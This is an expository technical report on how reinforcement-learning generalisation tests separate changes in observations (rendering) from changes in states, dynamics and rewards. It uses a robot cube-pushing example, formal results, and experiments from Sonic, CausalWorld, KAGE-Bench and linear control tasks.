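# Observation-level and state-level variation in tests of reinforcement-learning generalisation

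## States, observations and what a test can change

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Researchers test how well the trained program generalises by running it in conditions it did not meet during training. These conditions can differ only in how the world looks, or in the world itself, such as where things are, how they move or what counts as success.

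Consider a robot arm that learns to push a red cube across a table to a painted mark, with a camera image as its only information about the scene. After training, an experimenter could change the task in four ways:

- The cube is blue.
- The cube starts 10 cm further to the left.
- The cube is heavier, though it looks the same.
- The mark has moved.

A robot that fails in any of these conditions has failed to generalise, but the failures mean different things. The blue cube needs exactly the same pushes as the red one, while a cube in a new place, a heavier cube or a new destination needs different pushes.

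### Agents, states and camera images

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent picks an action, such as a small movement of the arm, and the environment moves to a new situation and produces a reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that links what it receives to what it does. An episode is one attempt at the task, from when the experimenter sets down the cube until the cube arrives or time runs out.

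The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting therefore favours quick solutions. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

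The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T and a distribution p over starting states. A state contains the facts that determine what happens next and what reward follows. In the cube task, these are the positions and velocities of the cube and the arm's joints. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, once the current state and action are known, earlier history does not affect these probabilities.

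The robot in the example receives an image, not the state. The gripper may hide the cube in the image, and the image shows no velocities. A partially observable Markov decision process covers this case by adding a set of observations O and an emission function φ, which maps a state to an observation. The emission function is also called the observation function or rendering kernel, and some definitions make it random to allow for sensor noise. In a simulator, it is the code that draws the image. Two different states can produce the same image, so many policies take in a history of observations and not only the latest one.

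An image of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels holds 49,152 numbers. An agent that works from images therefore usually has an encoder, the part of its neural network that compresses the image into a much shorter vector. This vector is the representation of the scene that the agent uses to choose its actions.

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator with a task that closely resembles the cube task, in which a robot called TriFinger pushes a block to a goal position. The simulator has two emission functions, which makes it easy to see what an emission function does. One gives the agent a list of quantities such as joint positions and block velocities. The other gives it six colour images, three of the current scene and three of the goal, from the same three cameras. The block, the robot and the physics are the same in both modes.

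### A family of environments

A single decision process has no place for "the same task, but with a blue cube". Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a contextual Markov decision process, which describes a whole family of environments at once:

M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′ | c), p(c))

Its elements do the following work.

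- C is the set of contexts. A context c is the random seed, label or list of parameters that specifies one version of the environment, for instance the cube's colour and mass and the place of the mark.
- p(c) is the probability of each context. The environment draws one at the start of an episode.
- S′ is the set of underlying states, such as cube and arm positions.
- p(s′ | c) is the distribution of starting states in context c.
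- A is the set of actions, which is the same in every context.
- T is the transition function. It may depend on the context, but it can never change the context in the middle of an episode.
- R is the reward function, which may also depend on the context.
- O is the set of observations, and φ is the emission function, which now takes both the underlying state and the context as input.

Here "state" always means the underlying state s′, although the full state of this process is formally the pair of s′ and c. Under the formal definition, painting the cube would change the state, which would erase the distinction between how things look and the underlying facts. The cube's colour and mass both belong to the context, but colour reaches the agent only through φ, while mass acts only through T.

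### Four kinds of variation

Four elements of the tuple can differ between contexts: the emission function, the starting states, the dynamics and the reward. Kirk and colleagues sort test environments by which of these vary, and call the categories observation, state, dynamics and reward variation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) use the same four headings in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*. Their examples are an object's colour or the camera angle for observation, the initial positions of objects for state, gravity or friction for dynamics, and the goal for reward. They add that most studies do not explicitly separate state from observation, so a reader often has to work out from the experimental set-up which one changed.

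Roboticists sometimes classify the same changes differently. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) covers robots that act on camera images and a language instruction. A change is visual if it alters the initial images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. One change can have several of these labels. The table applies both schemes to the cube.

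| Changed version | Element that differs | Kind of variation | Label in the robotics scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | Emission function φ | Observation | Visual |
| Start 10 cm to the left | Starting states p(s′ given c) | State | Visual and behavioural |
| Heavier cube | Transition function T | Dynamics | Behavioural |
| Moved mark | Reward function R | Reward | Visual and behavioural, or semantic and behavioural if only the instruction changes |

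In this report, observation-level variation means that only the emission function differs between training and test, while the states, dynamics and rewards stay the same. State-level variation means that the states the agent starts from, and therefore has to handle, differ between training and test.

Kirk and colleagues use "state variation" to mean a new distribution of starting states, which only implicitly widens the set of states that the agent may meet. A heavier cube slides less far after each push and so passes through positions that the light cube never occupied, but this is dynamics variation. Likewise, if the blue colour causes the policy to make errors, the agent may push the cube into a corner that it never reached in training. The colour change has then led the agent to a new state, but the experimenter has changed only the observation.

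The images also do not show which kind of change has taken place. Moving the cube 10 cm changes the picture even though the rule for drawing it stays the same, while swapping in a heavier cube leaves the first picture unchanged. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two changes hide each other. At first, the agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes and on the right in 30%, and an accurate camera shows which side it is on. Then the two proportions swap and the camera image is mirrored. The agent's first observation is still "left" 70% of the time, so the distribution of first observations is unchanged, but "left" now means that the agent is on the right. The agent's own data can reveal the change only once it acts and its movements appear reversed.

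Wibowo and colleagues also list a fifth source of change, the implementation of the policy, for example when engineers run the same network at lower numerical precision. This change concerns the agent's hardware and software, and none of the four versions of the cube task corresponds to it.

The moved mark fits its category least well. If the modeller treats the mark's position as part of the underlying state and defines reward as the cube's closeness to the mark, moving the mark changes the starting state but not the reward function. If the position is part of the context, the reward function varies. Kirk and colleagues list CausalWorld under reward variation, even though it scores every goal by the same rule, the share of the goal shape that the blocks fill. They also point out that the agent usually needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy could succeed in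 every context. CausalWorld's image mode provides this through the three goal pictures. In the cube task the painted mark provides it, so moving the mark also changes the image.

CausalWorld lets an experimenter vary these properties one at a time and gives each two separate ranges of values. Block colours, for example, have red, green and blue intensities from 0 to 0.5 in one range and from 0.5 to 1 in the other. Ahmed and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms, using five random seeds for each, and scored every agent over 200 episodes per test. Agents trained on a single fixed version of the pushing task did well when the block started in a new position but poorly when the goal moved. Training with varied goals removed the second weakness. The agents probably coped with new starting positions because they had already visited those states while pushing the block around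 during exploration.

### The zero-shot test and the generalisation gap

All the tests so far are zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no data from the new conditions beforehand and no further training in them. In terms of the contextual process, the experimenter picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts from C. The agent learns only in the training contexts, and its score is its expected return in the test contexts. A policy with memory may still adjust to what it encounters within an episode.

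Writing J(π; C) for the expected return of policy π averaged over a set of contexts C, the generalisation gap is

Gap(π) = J(π; C_train) − J(π; C_test)

Suppose an episode of the cube task returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A robot that succeeds in 90% of episodes with the red cube and 60% with the blue one has a gap of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A robot that waves its arm at random and gets the cube to the mark in 2% of episodes with either cube has a gap of zero.

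The random robot cannot do the task, but it generalises perfectly if the gap is the only measure. In one sense this is correct, because its actions do not depend on the image and so a change of colour cannot affect them. The robot has complete invariance, meaning that it gives the same representation, or the same action, for different renderings of the same state.

Ahmed and colleagues trained some agents with every property of the pushing task changing at random in every episode, and these agents learned no relevant skill, even after 100 million time steps. A generalisation gap computed for them would be close to zero, but only because they had almost no training performance to lose. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in *KAGE-Bench*, a set of visual tests in a simple platform game, and report distance travelled, progress towards the goal and success rate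 alongside the return.

A gap can also be misleading if the moved mark is closer to the cube. The test is then easier than the training task, so a small or even negative gap is weak evidence of what the agent has learned. If rewards in the two conditions are on different scales, the size of the gap has no clear meaning.

Kirk and colleagues recommend judging algorithms by test performance first and using the gap between training and test scores as a supplementary measure. The gap is useful because benchmark tasks are often very unlike the tasks for which people eventually want an agent. Of two algorithms, the one with the lower test score but the smaller gap may be the safer choice for a new setting, because its performance there should stay closer to what its developers saw in training. A reader needs at least two of the three numbers (training score, test score, gap) to interpret any of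 them.

### What the available environments vary

Kirk and colleagues also counted what researchers could vary with the environments available when the survey came out in January 2023. Of 55 environments, 42 vary the state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Most vary more than one of these, but ten vary only the observation, nine only the state and one only the dynamics. None varies only the reward. These figures come from the survey's text. The rows of its table add up to 43 for state and 21 for reward, but the difference is too small to change the overall pattern.

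The ranking partly reflects how much engineering each kind of variation takes. Redrawing a scene or rearranging its objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics, and if the reward varies, the designer must also find a way to tell the agent its goal. Kirk and colleagues considered only CausalWorld easy to use for all four kinds.

The table also shows that observations seldom varied alone. Nineteen environments combine observation changes with some other variation, and in 18 of those the starting states vary too. Some of these environments let the experimenter set each property separately, while others generate everything from a random seed. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, is one of the latter. Its agents typically train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range. A new seed can change both the artwork and the layout, so the experimenter cannot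 tell from a lower score on unseen levels which of the two caused it.

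## Why tests that change only the observation are kept separate

A test that changes only the emission function avoids the ambiguity of Procgen's scores, because the layouts stay the same. The reasoning rests on three premises:

1. The states, actions, dynamics, rewards and starting states are the same in training and in the test.
2. The best action in each state depends only on the available actions, the dynamics and the rewards, so it is also the same.
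3. The new images still show what the agent needs to know to choose that action.

If all three hold, any loss of return comes from how the policy responds to the new images.

In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) define a policy as visually general if its return changes by less than a small amount ε when only the observation function changes. They also assume that the optimal policy, written as a rule from states to actions, is the same under every rendering. This needs no separate assumption, because the best action for a known state does not depend on the observation function. Only the third premise can fail.

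In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) propose the broader requirement that a benchmark have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. They compare this with image classification, where a picture of a dog still shows a dog after its brightness changes. New textures in a game likewise do not change the best action, but a hidden change in gravity does. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent receives only its current joint positions and velocities. These do not reveal the strength of gravity, so no policy without memory can act optimally in both weak and strong gravity.

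A cube that starts 10 cm to the left also meets this requirement, because one policy can contain the right push for every position. But the agent may never have practised the pushes that the new position needs, so a failure could come from poor perception or missing skill. The blue cube needs no new pushes, so a failure with it can be attributed to poor perception.

Unchanged optimality guarantees only that a good policy exists. Irpan and Song point out that a policy can earn the highest possible reward in training and still fall short elsewhere. For example, an agent that has only seen a red cube has no evidence that colour is irrelevant, so it may learn to push whatever is red, which works perfectly in training but fails when the cube is a different colour.

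### The induced state policy

Cherepanov and colleagues prove a theorem in the KAGE-Bench paper that makes the argument exact. Let ξ stand for a visual configuration, such as a choice of background and lighting. Let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the renderer draws image o when the state is s, and π(a | o) the probability that the policy picks action a on receiving that image. The induced state policy is

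π_ξ(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) O_ξ(do | s)

The integral is a weighted average over all the images the renderer might draw for one state. Suppose that in some state the renderer draws a clear image 90% of the time and an image with glare 10% of the time. If the policy picks the correct action with probability 0.99 on the clear image and 0.59 on the image with glare, the induced probability of the correct action is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

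Write M for the task itself, with its states, dynamics and rewards, and M_ξ for the same task seen through rendering ξ. The theorem is then

J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M)

The image-based policy earns the same expected return as its induced state policy would in the unchanged task. The gap in return between two renderings is therefore the gap in return between two state policies in the same task.

The proof starts with a single time step. The renderer samples an image given the state, the policy samples an action given the image, and the environment samples the next state given the old state and the action. The image affects the future only through the action, so sampling the action directly from π_ξ gives the same probabilities for states and actions. Both processes begin from the same distribution of starting states, so the argument extends step by step to whole episodes. The expected return must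 therefore match too, as must the expected value of distance travelled, success and any other score computed only from states and actions.

The theorem does not explain why π_ξ changed. The encoder may have stopped representing the cube's position, or it may still represent the position in a form that the rest of the network can no longer use.

The theorem also covers only policies without memory. The main agents in KAGE-Bench act on a single image, so the theorem applies to them directly. Many other agents receive several recent images at once. In *DMC-VB*, a dataset for learning control from images with visual distractors, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) give their agents three consecutive frames and find this crucial for learning. Such an agent's action depends on earlier images, and therefore on earlier states, which π_ξ(a | s) leaves out. The argument still works if the whole history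 of states and actions replaces s, because the dynamics and rewards still don't depend on the image. The comparison is then between two rules that act on histories, which are much harder to inspect.

### How small errors add up

In a hypothetical 20-step corridor, one wrong action ends the episode. The agent's induced policy chooses the correct action at each step with probability 0.99 under the training rendering and 0.95 under a new rendering.

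| Correct actions per step | Success (all 20 steps) | Mean progress along the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99²⁰ = 82% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.95²⁰ = 36% | 61% |

Mean progress is the average of p, p², and so on up to p²⁰, where p is the chance of a correct action. Here, a loss of 4 percentage points per step lowered success by 46 points and progress by 29 points. Someone who looked at only one of these measures would miss that the agent usually fails under the new rendering but covers most of the route on average.

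The example assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere, but if the renderer and the policy are deterministic, the agent makes the same mistakes in the same places every time. An agent that misreads one of the 20 positions is correct in 95% of states but never reaches the end. Its progress is 95% if the misread position is the last and zero if it is the first. The share of images that an agent reads correctly is therefore a poor guide to its success.

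Errors do less harm in most tasks than in this corridor. A robot that pushes a cube slightly off course, for example, can often correct it with the next push. An early error can also lead the agent into unfamiliar states where it would act badly even with the old images, so not every later mistake comes from misreading the new ones.

### The action-replay check

An experimenter can verify the first premise with an action-replay check:

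1. Run an episode under the training rendering, and save the starting state, the random seed and every action.
2. Restore the same start and seed under the test rendering, and play back the same actions without using the images.
3. Compare the states and rewards at every step. They must match.

The actions must come from the recording. If the agent chose its actions again, it might act differently on seeing the new images, and the states would then diverge even if only the appearance of the environment had changed.

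Replaying one recorded run checks only the states that run visits, so a thorough check also replays random actions and actions that push into the altered objects. The simulator should use separate random-number streams for physics and graphics, because otherwise one extra draw for the background could alter every later draw for the physics. On a physical robot, nobody can restore the starting state exactly, so the comparison has to be statistical.

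The check is useful even in a simulator built for visual tests. KAGE-Bench's configuration file contains both physics and visual settings, and Cherepanov and colleagues isolate visual changes by pairing configurations that differ only in rendering.

| Change to the cube task | Result of the replay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Recoloured cube | States and rewards match | Observation-level |
| Moved camera | They match if actions do not depend on the camera's position | Observation-level |
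| Moved cube | States differ before the first action | State-level |
| Mug added to the table (a physical distractor) | Cube, arm and rewards match until something touches the mug | Depends on where the mug stands |
| New cube colour when the instruction names the old one | States match, rewards may not | Depends on which object the instruction now describes |

Moving the camera changes only the observation, provided the robot's commands don't depend on the camera's position. Some robots use commands such as "move left in the image". If the camera moves, the same command sends the arm in a different direction, so the dynamics change as well as the observation.

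A mug in a far corner that the arm cannot reach changes only the observation, as a picture of a mug would. A mug between the cube and the mark blocks the old path, so the best action changes too. A test with physical distractors can contain both cases. The LIBERO-Plus results later in the report include such distractors, as well as instructions that name colours.

Suppose the instruction is "push the red cube" and the table holds a red cube and a blue one. If the experimenter swaps their colours, the instruction now refers to the other cube. If the reward follows the instruction, it changes too, and the replay shows the change. If the programmer forgot to update the reward, the replay shows a perfect match, even though the test now penalises an agent for following the instruction. Changing the instruction to "push the blue cube" when the colours are swapped keeps the task the same.

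### Background videos

When a video plays behind the robot, the image depends on the current video frame as well as the state of the task, so it changes even when the cube and arm are still. The video adds a state that the agent can see but cannot influence, since frame 31 follows frame 30 whatever the arm does.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, give a formal model of this situation. Their example is an agent walking through a park beside a pond, with ducks, passers-by and changing light in view. They split the full state into an endogenous part s, such as the agent's position, and an exogenous part, written e here, such as the positions of the ducks. The transition function then splits into two factors:

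T(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × T_e(e′ | e)

The action appears only in the first factor. The agent does not affect the ducks, and they do not affect where it goes.

The reward in the cube task depends only on the cube, so the video doesn't change the best action. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a more general result, in which variables the agent can't control may add their own term to the reward. For example, if a robot earned a bonus whenever the video showed sunshine, it would get the same bonus however it acted, so the best policy for the rest of the reward would also be the best policy overall.

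Successive frames of a background video resemble each other, so if a bright frame causes a wrong action, the next frame will probably be bright too, and the errors come in runs. The theorem about induced policies also applies to this case once the pair (s, e) replaces s. A replay with a background video should compare the task states and rewards but not the video frames.

A video can also make learning much harder without changing the optimum. For example, 100 arrangements of the cube and arm and 500 video frames give 50,000 combinations. Efroni and colleagues show that some representation-learning methods create a separate internal state for each combination. If the endogenous dynamics are nearly deterministic, the amount of data their own algorithm needs depends on the number of endogenous states and not directly on the number of exogenous ones.

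A person walking behind the table fits this model. If the person stops to watch the arm, the agent's actions now influence the background and the model no longer holds exactly. A camera on a motorised stand that follows its own schedule also fits, but a camera on the robot's wrist does not, because the agent moves it.

### When the new image hides something

A completely black image passes the action-replay check because the cube and arm move exactly as before. But the agent can no longer see them, so the third premise fails.

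Ortiz and colleagues provide a less extreme case. In one of their simulated tasks, a four-legged "ant" walks through a maze to a green sphere. They recorded images of the same runs with the sphere visible and with it hidden, so the states and rewards are identical. An agent trained on images with the sphere visible could not be expected to walk straight to the goal when the sphere is hidden, because the images no longer show where the goal is. Ortiz and colleagues hid the sphere to study how agents can learn useful representations beforehand, not to test robustness to a visual change.

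Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, exclude such cases with a block assumption, under which two different states can never produce the same image, even under different renderings. Each image therefore identifies its state. Without the assumption, one image could fit several states with very different prospects for reward, and the paper's performance guarantees could fail. They expect the assumption to hold for many real-world scenes, such as when a camera views ordinary objects from different angles.

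The words "even under two different renderings" matter for the mirrored camera described by Wibowo and colleagues. Each image contains all the information, but the same image represents opposite positions under the two renderings. A policy that has no memory and cannot tell which camera is in use therefore cannot be right in both cases. Mahajan and Zhang avoid this problem by giving their agent the context as an extra input. Moving the camera without mirroring the image is usually less of a problem, because the edges of the table reveal the new viewpoint.

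The block assumption is stricter than the third premise, which requires only that the image determine the best action. The image can do that without determining the whole state. For example, a shadow that hides the base of the robot makes no difference to the next push.

A gap can be misleading when the changed observations leave out information the policy needs. Suppose the cube is equally likely to start on the left or the right, the robot has only one push, and a new camera angle hides the cube. No policy can then succeed more than half the time. If the robot's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, it has done as well as possible with those images, and the gap of 0.4 is due to the camera's position rather than a weakness of the policy.

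### Three controls

Three further agents help to separate these explanations.

One comparison is with an agent trained from the start on the test rendering. If that agent does well, the new images contain enough information for the task, and the original agent failed to transfer what it had learned. If it does badly, the result is ambiguous, because the images may lack information the task requires or may be harder to learn from.

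Another useful baseline is an agent that uses no relevant visual information, such as one that repeats a fixed action. In the KAGE-Bench game, Cherepanov and colleagues found that holding down "right" and "jump" completes the course in 59% of episodes, so a 50% success rate in that game is no evidence that an agent uses what it sees. Return does distinguish the fixed action from trained agents. It was about −5,000 for the fixed action, while trained agents averaged between −118 and −293 in the training conditions of the six groups of tests. Random actions never completed the course, but their return was about −3,900, better than that of the fixed action.

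The last control is an agent that receives the true state. Ortiz and colleagues use such agents as an upper bound, and they call the difference in performance between these and image-based agents the representation gap. The gap was large for their main agents, which learn by imitating recorded behaviour rather than by trial and error. The bound is practical rather than theoretical, because the state-based agents are also imperfectly trained. The state may also include information, such as velocities, that a single image does not show.

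The following invented results for the cube task show how the controls work together. The visual change is dim lighting.

| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested in normal light | 90% |
| Trained in normal light, tested in dim light | 60% |
| Trained and tested in dim light | 88% |
| Repeats one fixed push | 25% |
| Receives the true state | 95% |

Training in dim light recovers 28 of the 30 lost points, so the dim images contain nearly all the information needed for the task. The original agent still makes some use of the image in dim light, since it scores 60%, well above the 25% of the fixed push. Its advantage over that blind baseline is 35 points in dim light, down from 65 in normal light. The 5-point gap between 90% and 95% already existed in normal light, so dim light did not cause it.

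### Vision and control

Some researchers might object that tests that change only the observation belong to computer vision. Kirk and colleagues describe visual variation as exactly the kind that occurs in computer vision, and say that many methods from that field carry over. They would like to see more work on changes in states, dynamics and rewards, which raise problems specific to reinforcement learning.

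The objection is right about where the difficulty starts, but an agent's mistake changes what it sees next, while a classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph. The corridor example shows that accuracy on individual images does not determine whether an agent succeeds.

Training also differs because an agent gathers its own data, so a change to its images can alter what it later experiences. Kirk and colleagues report research in which simply adding distorted copies of the training images made the agent's estimates of future reward noisier and its learning less stable. Mahajan and Zhang consider domain randomisation (training on many random versions of a scene) to be effective for supervised perception in robotics but insufficient for good performance in control.

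The objection is also a reason to keep the tests apart. A researcher who wants to study new layouts or dynamics does not want unfamiliar textures to affect the result. For such work, Kirk and colleagues recommend visually simple environments, which also require less computation.

### Isolated changes and real deployments

Another objection is that real deployments rarely change one thing at a time. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, weather and time of day change the images, a new city changes the starting states, a different road surface changes the dynamics, and a new destination changes the reward. Rain can change the view and the tyres' grip at the same time.

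Someone deciding whether to deploy a car needs a test that combines all these changes. If the car fails, though, the combined test does not show whether to improve its cameras, its training routes or its braking. Isolated tests can help identify what to improve, but adding up their results does not predict the result of the combined test. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in training conditions, 80% with new colours and 70% with new positions. If the two losses added up, the robot would succeed 60% of the time with both changes. If it actually succeeds 40% of the time, combining the changes has lowered its success rate by another 20 percentage points. Only a study that tests the training conditions, each change alone and both changes together can reveal this. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore present KAGE-Bench as a diagnostic tool and not as a stand-in for real-world performance.

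To run such a study, an experimenter must be able to set each factor separately. In 21 of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, a random seed generates at least part of the content. Where the seed controls everything, the experimenter can choose only how many seeds to use in training: one, a small set, or nearly all. Measuring the effect of colour alone would require labelling the generated levels by hand or modifying the generator.

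With controllable factors, an experimenter can also test new combinations of familiar values. For example, the agent could train with red cubes all over the table and blue cubes only on the left, and then be tested with a blue cube on the right. When levels are generated entirely from a seed, it is difficult even to confirm that a combination was missing from training.

Random generation is useful because designers can rarely produce enough different layouts by hand. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using a generator for variety while the experimenter controls the factors under study. Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional climbing game, for example, generates its floor plans from a seed but lets the experimenter set the visual appearance. The experimenter can therefore change either the floor plan or the appearance while keeping the other fixed.

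## Irrelevant features in Sonic and in linear control tasks

An agent that learns to push whatever is red relies on a feature that predicts the right action in training but is irrelevant to the task. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as overfitting observationally when it depends on irrelevant properties of its training observations, even though the underlying dynamics are the same everywhere. They first noticed it in a video game, then built artificial tasks in which they controlled the irrelevant features exactly.

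### The Sonic scoreboard

In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, until the agents reached a reward of 5,000. They then tested the agents on 11 unseen levels. Each agent processed images with either NatureCNN, which has three convolutional layers, or IMPALA, a deeper network with residual connections, which let a signal skip some layers.

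Song and colleagues drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the top-left corner, along with clouds and background textures. None of these affects where Sonic can run or jump, but they all change as Sonic advances. The game is deterministic, so the same button presses in the same level always lead to the same place. An agent could therefore learn to jump when the timer reads 12 seconds instead of when Sonic reaches a gap.

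Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how much the scoreboard mattered. In the first, agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached a training reward of 5,000. In the second, agents trained with a black rectangle over the scoreboard did better on the unseen levels.

| Network | Test reward, scoreboard visible in training | Test reward, scoreboard covered in training | Increase |
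|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 11% |

The increases are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. But test reward stayed far below 5,000 even with the scoreboard covered. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because test episodes began at several positions within the levels, but the different starting positions probably don't explain most of the shortfall.

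One likely cause is the layout of the levels. According to *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which introduced the Sonic benchmark, each zone of the game has its own textures and objects, and the acts within a zone differ in layout. An unseen level can therefore look different and also require new jumps. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, adds that agents struggled to generalise from Sonic's few training levels, which made progress hard to measure.

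### Separating the features

To remove the effect of layout, Song and colleagues kept a single task and changed only how the agent observes it. Their emission function has the form

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

- θ identifies the level, and so plays the role of the context c.
- f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the positions of the player and the monsters.
- g_θ produces features whose relation to the state changes from level to level, such as the background.
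- h combines the two sets of features into one observation.

The level affects only the emission function, so these tasks pass the action-replay check by design. In the linear tasks below, f(s) also keeps all of the state's information. Any generalisation gap must therefore come from the policy's use of g_θ(s).

Both f and g_θ take the state as input, so within one level g_θ(s) can predict the right action as well as f(s). The ducks and background videos described earlier move independently of the agent, so they are uncorrelated distractors. Song and colleagues instead studied correlated features, because these can make training easier while harming performance elsewhere.

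Uncorrelated features can also cause failures, but for a different reason. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The keys were red or green in training, and their colour was unrelated to where the agent should go. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, earned an average reward of 0.94 with red or green keys but 0.80 with grey ones. The observations encode red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so the grey keys gave the network an input well outside its training range.

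The ten training runs in that experiment differed very little on the familiar red and green keys, with a standard deviation of at most 0.005, but on grey keys the standard deviation was 0.12. Training had fixed how the agents behaved with the familiar colours but left their response to grey largely to chance.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the state is a single number s, the distance of a cart from the centre of a track. The action is a movement added to s, so the best action is −s, which takes the cart to the centre. The agent observes two numbers, f(s) = s and g_w(s) = ws, where w depends on the level.

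Consider the policies

action = −[α · first + (1 − α) · second]

where α is the share of the weight on the first number. In training, w = 1 and the two numbers are equal. The action is −[αs + (1 − α)s] = −s, so the policy is perfect for every value of α.

In a test level with w = −1, the action becomes −[αs − (1 − α)s] = −(2α − 1)s, and the cart moves to 2(1 − α)s. The table shows results for a cart that starts at s = 1.

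| α | Position after one step, w = 1 | Position after one step, w = −1 | Position after five steps, w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 32 |

With α = 0.5, the two numbers cancel and the cart never moves. With α = 0, the policy pushes the wrong way and doubles the distance at every step. All four policies earn the same training reward, so we cannot tell from that reward whether a policy uses the relevant number or the merely correlated one. Training on both w = 1 and w = −1 singles out α = 1, because −(2α − 1)s equals −s only at that value.

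If training uses only w = 1, the starting weights determine which policy the agent learns. The policy is k₁ · first + k₂ · second, and it is perfect in training whenever k₁ + k₂ = −1. The two inputs are always equal in training, so each gradient descent step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays constant. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (−0.5, −0.5), so α = 0.5. Weights that start at (0.3, −0.3) end at (−0.2, −0.8), so α = 0.2 and the policy pushes the wrong way in the test level. Longer training does not help, because the training error is already zero.

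Song and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-step control problem with many dimensions. If the weights start at zero, training on m levels puts a share m/(m + 1) of the weight on the true features. This share is one half after one level, as in the cart example, and 91% after ten. Two levels are enough for the cart because w = 1 and w = −1 contradict each other. In the proof, however, each level's irrelevant features lie in new directions, so the policy can keep a little weight on all of them. Random starting weights add a further error, because gradient descent leaves weights unchanged in directions that no training observation contains.

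Starting states can also leave a policy undetermined. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) shows that a learned controller's success from unseen starting states depends on how much the system explores from the training states. This is a state-level problem, so new renderings of the same few starting states would not solve it.

### Linear control with 1,000 noise dimensions

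The linear quadratic regulator is a standard control problem that extends the cart example to many dimensions and many steps. The next state is As + Ba, where s is the current state, a is the action, and A and B are fixed matrices. The cost at each step is sᵀQs + aᵀRa, which penalises states far from zero and large actions. When the agent can see the state, the best action is a fixed matrix multiplied by the state.

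Song and colleagues instead gave the agent an observation made up of W_c s, which has 100 numbers, and W_θ s, which has 1,000. W_c was the same in every level, while each level had its own random W_θ. They call the second part noise, although each of its numbers is an exact function of the state. The policy was a matrix K that multiplied the whole observation. They could calculate the gradient of the cost exactly, so the results did not depend on chance in exploration.

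The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of noise dimensions, so quadrupling the dimensions roughly doubled the gap. The formula for the one-step problem does not predict this growth. Song and colleagues suggest that gradient descent reaches worse solutions when costs accumulate over many steps.

They then replaced K with a product of several matrices. A product of matrices is still a matrix, so the extra layers did not let the agent represent any new policy. Even so, adding layers or widening them reduced the gap. This is an example of implicit regularisation, in which training tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The larger networks ended with smaller overall weights. However, formulas that use the size of the weights to bound the gap in supervised learning predicted it poorly here.

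Sonar and colleagues repeated the experiment with code from Song's team and a 20-dimensional state. The table gives the cost in a new level after training on five levels. A controller that sees the true state has a cost of 32.1.

| Noise dimensions | One matrix | Two matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 70.3 | 54.3 |
| 1,000 | 78.6 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 94.7 | 79.1 |

For the single matrix, the excess over 32.1 rises from 14.2 to 62.6 as the noise dimensions increase from 100 to 2,000. This 4.4-fold rise is close to the 4.5 expected from square-root scaling. With 1,000 noise dimensions, adding the second matrix removes about 30% of the excess. Doubling the number of training levels to ten helps less, bringing the single matrix down only to 68.8.

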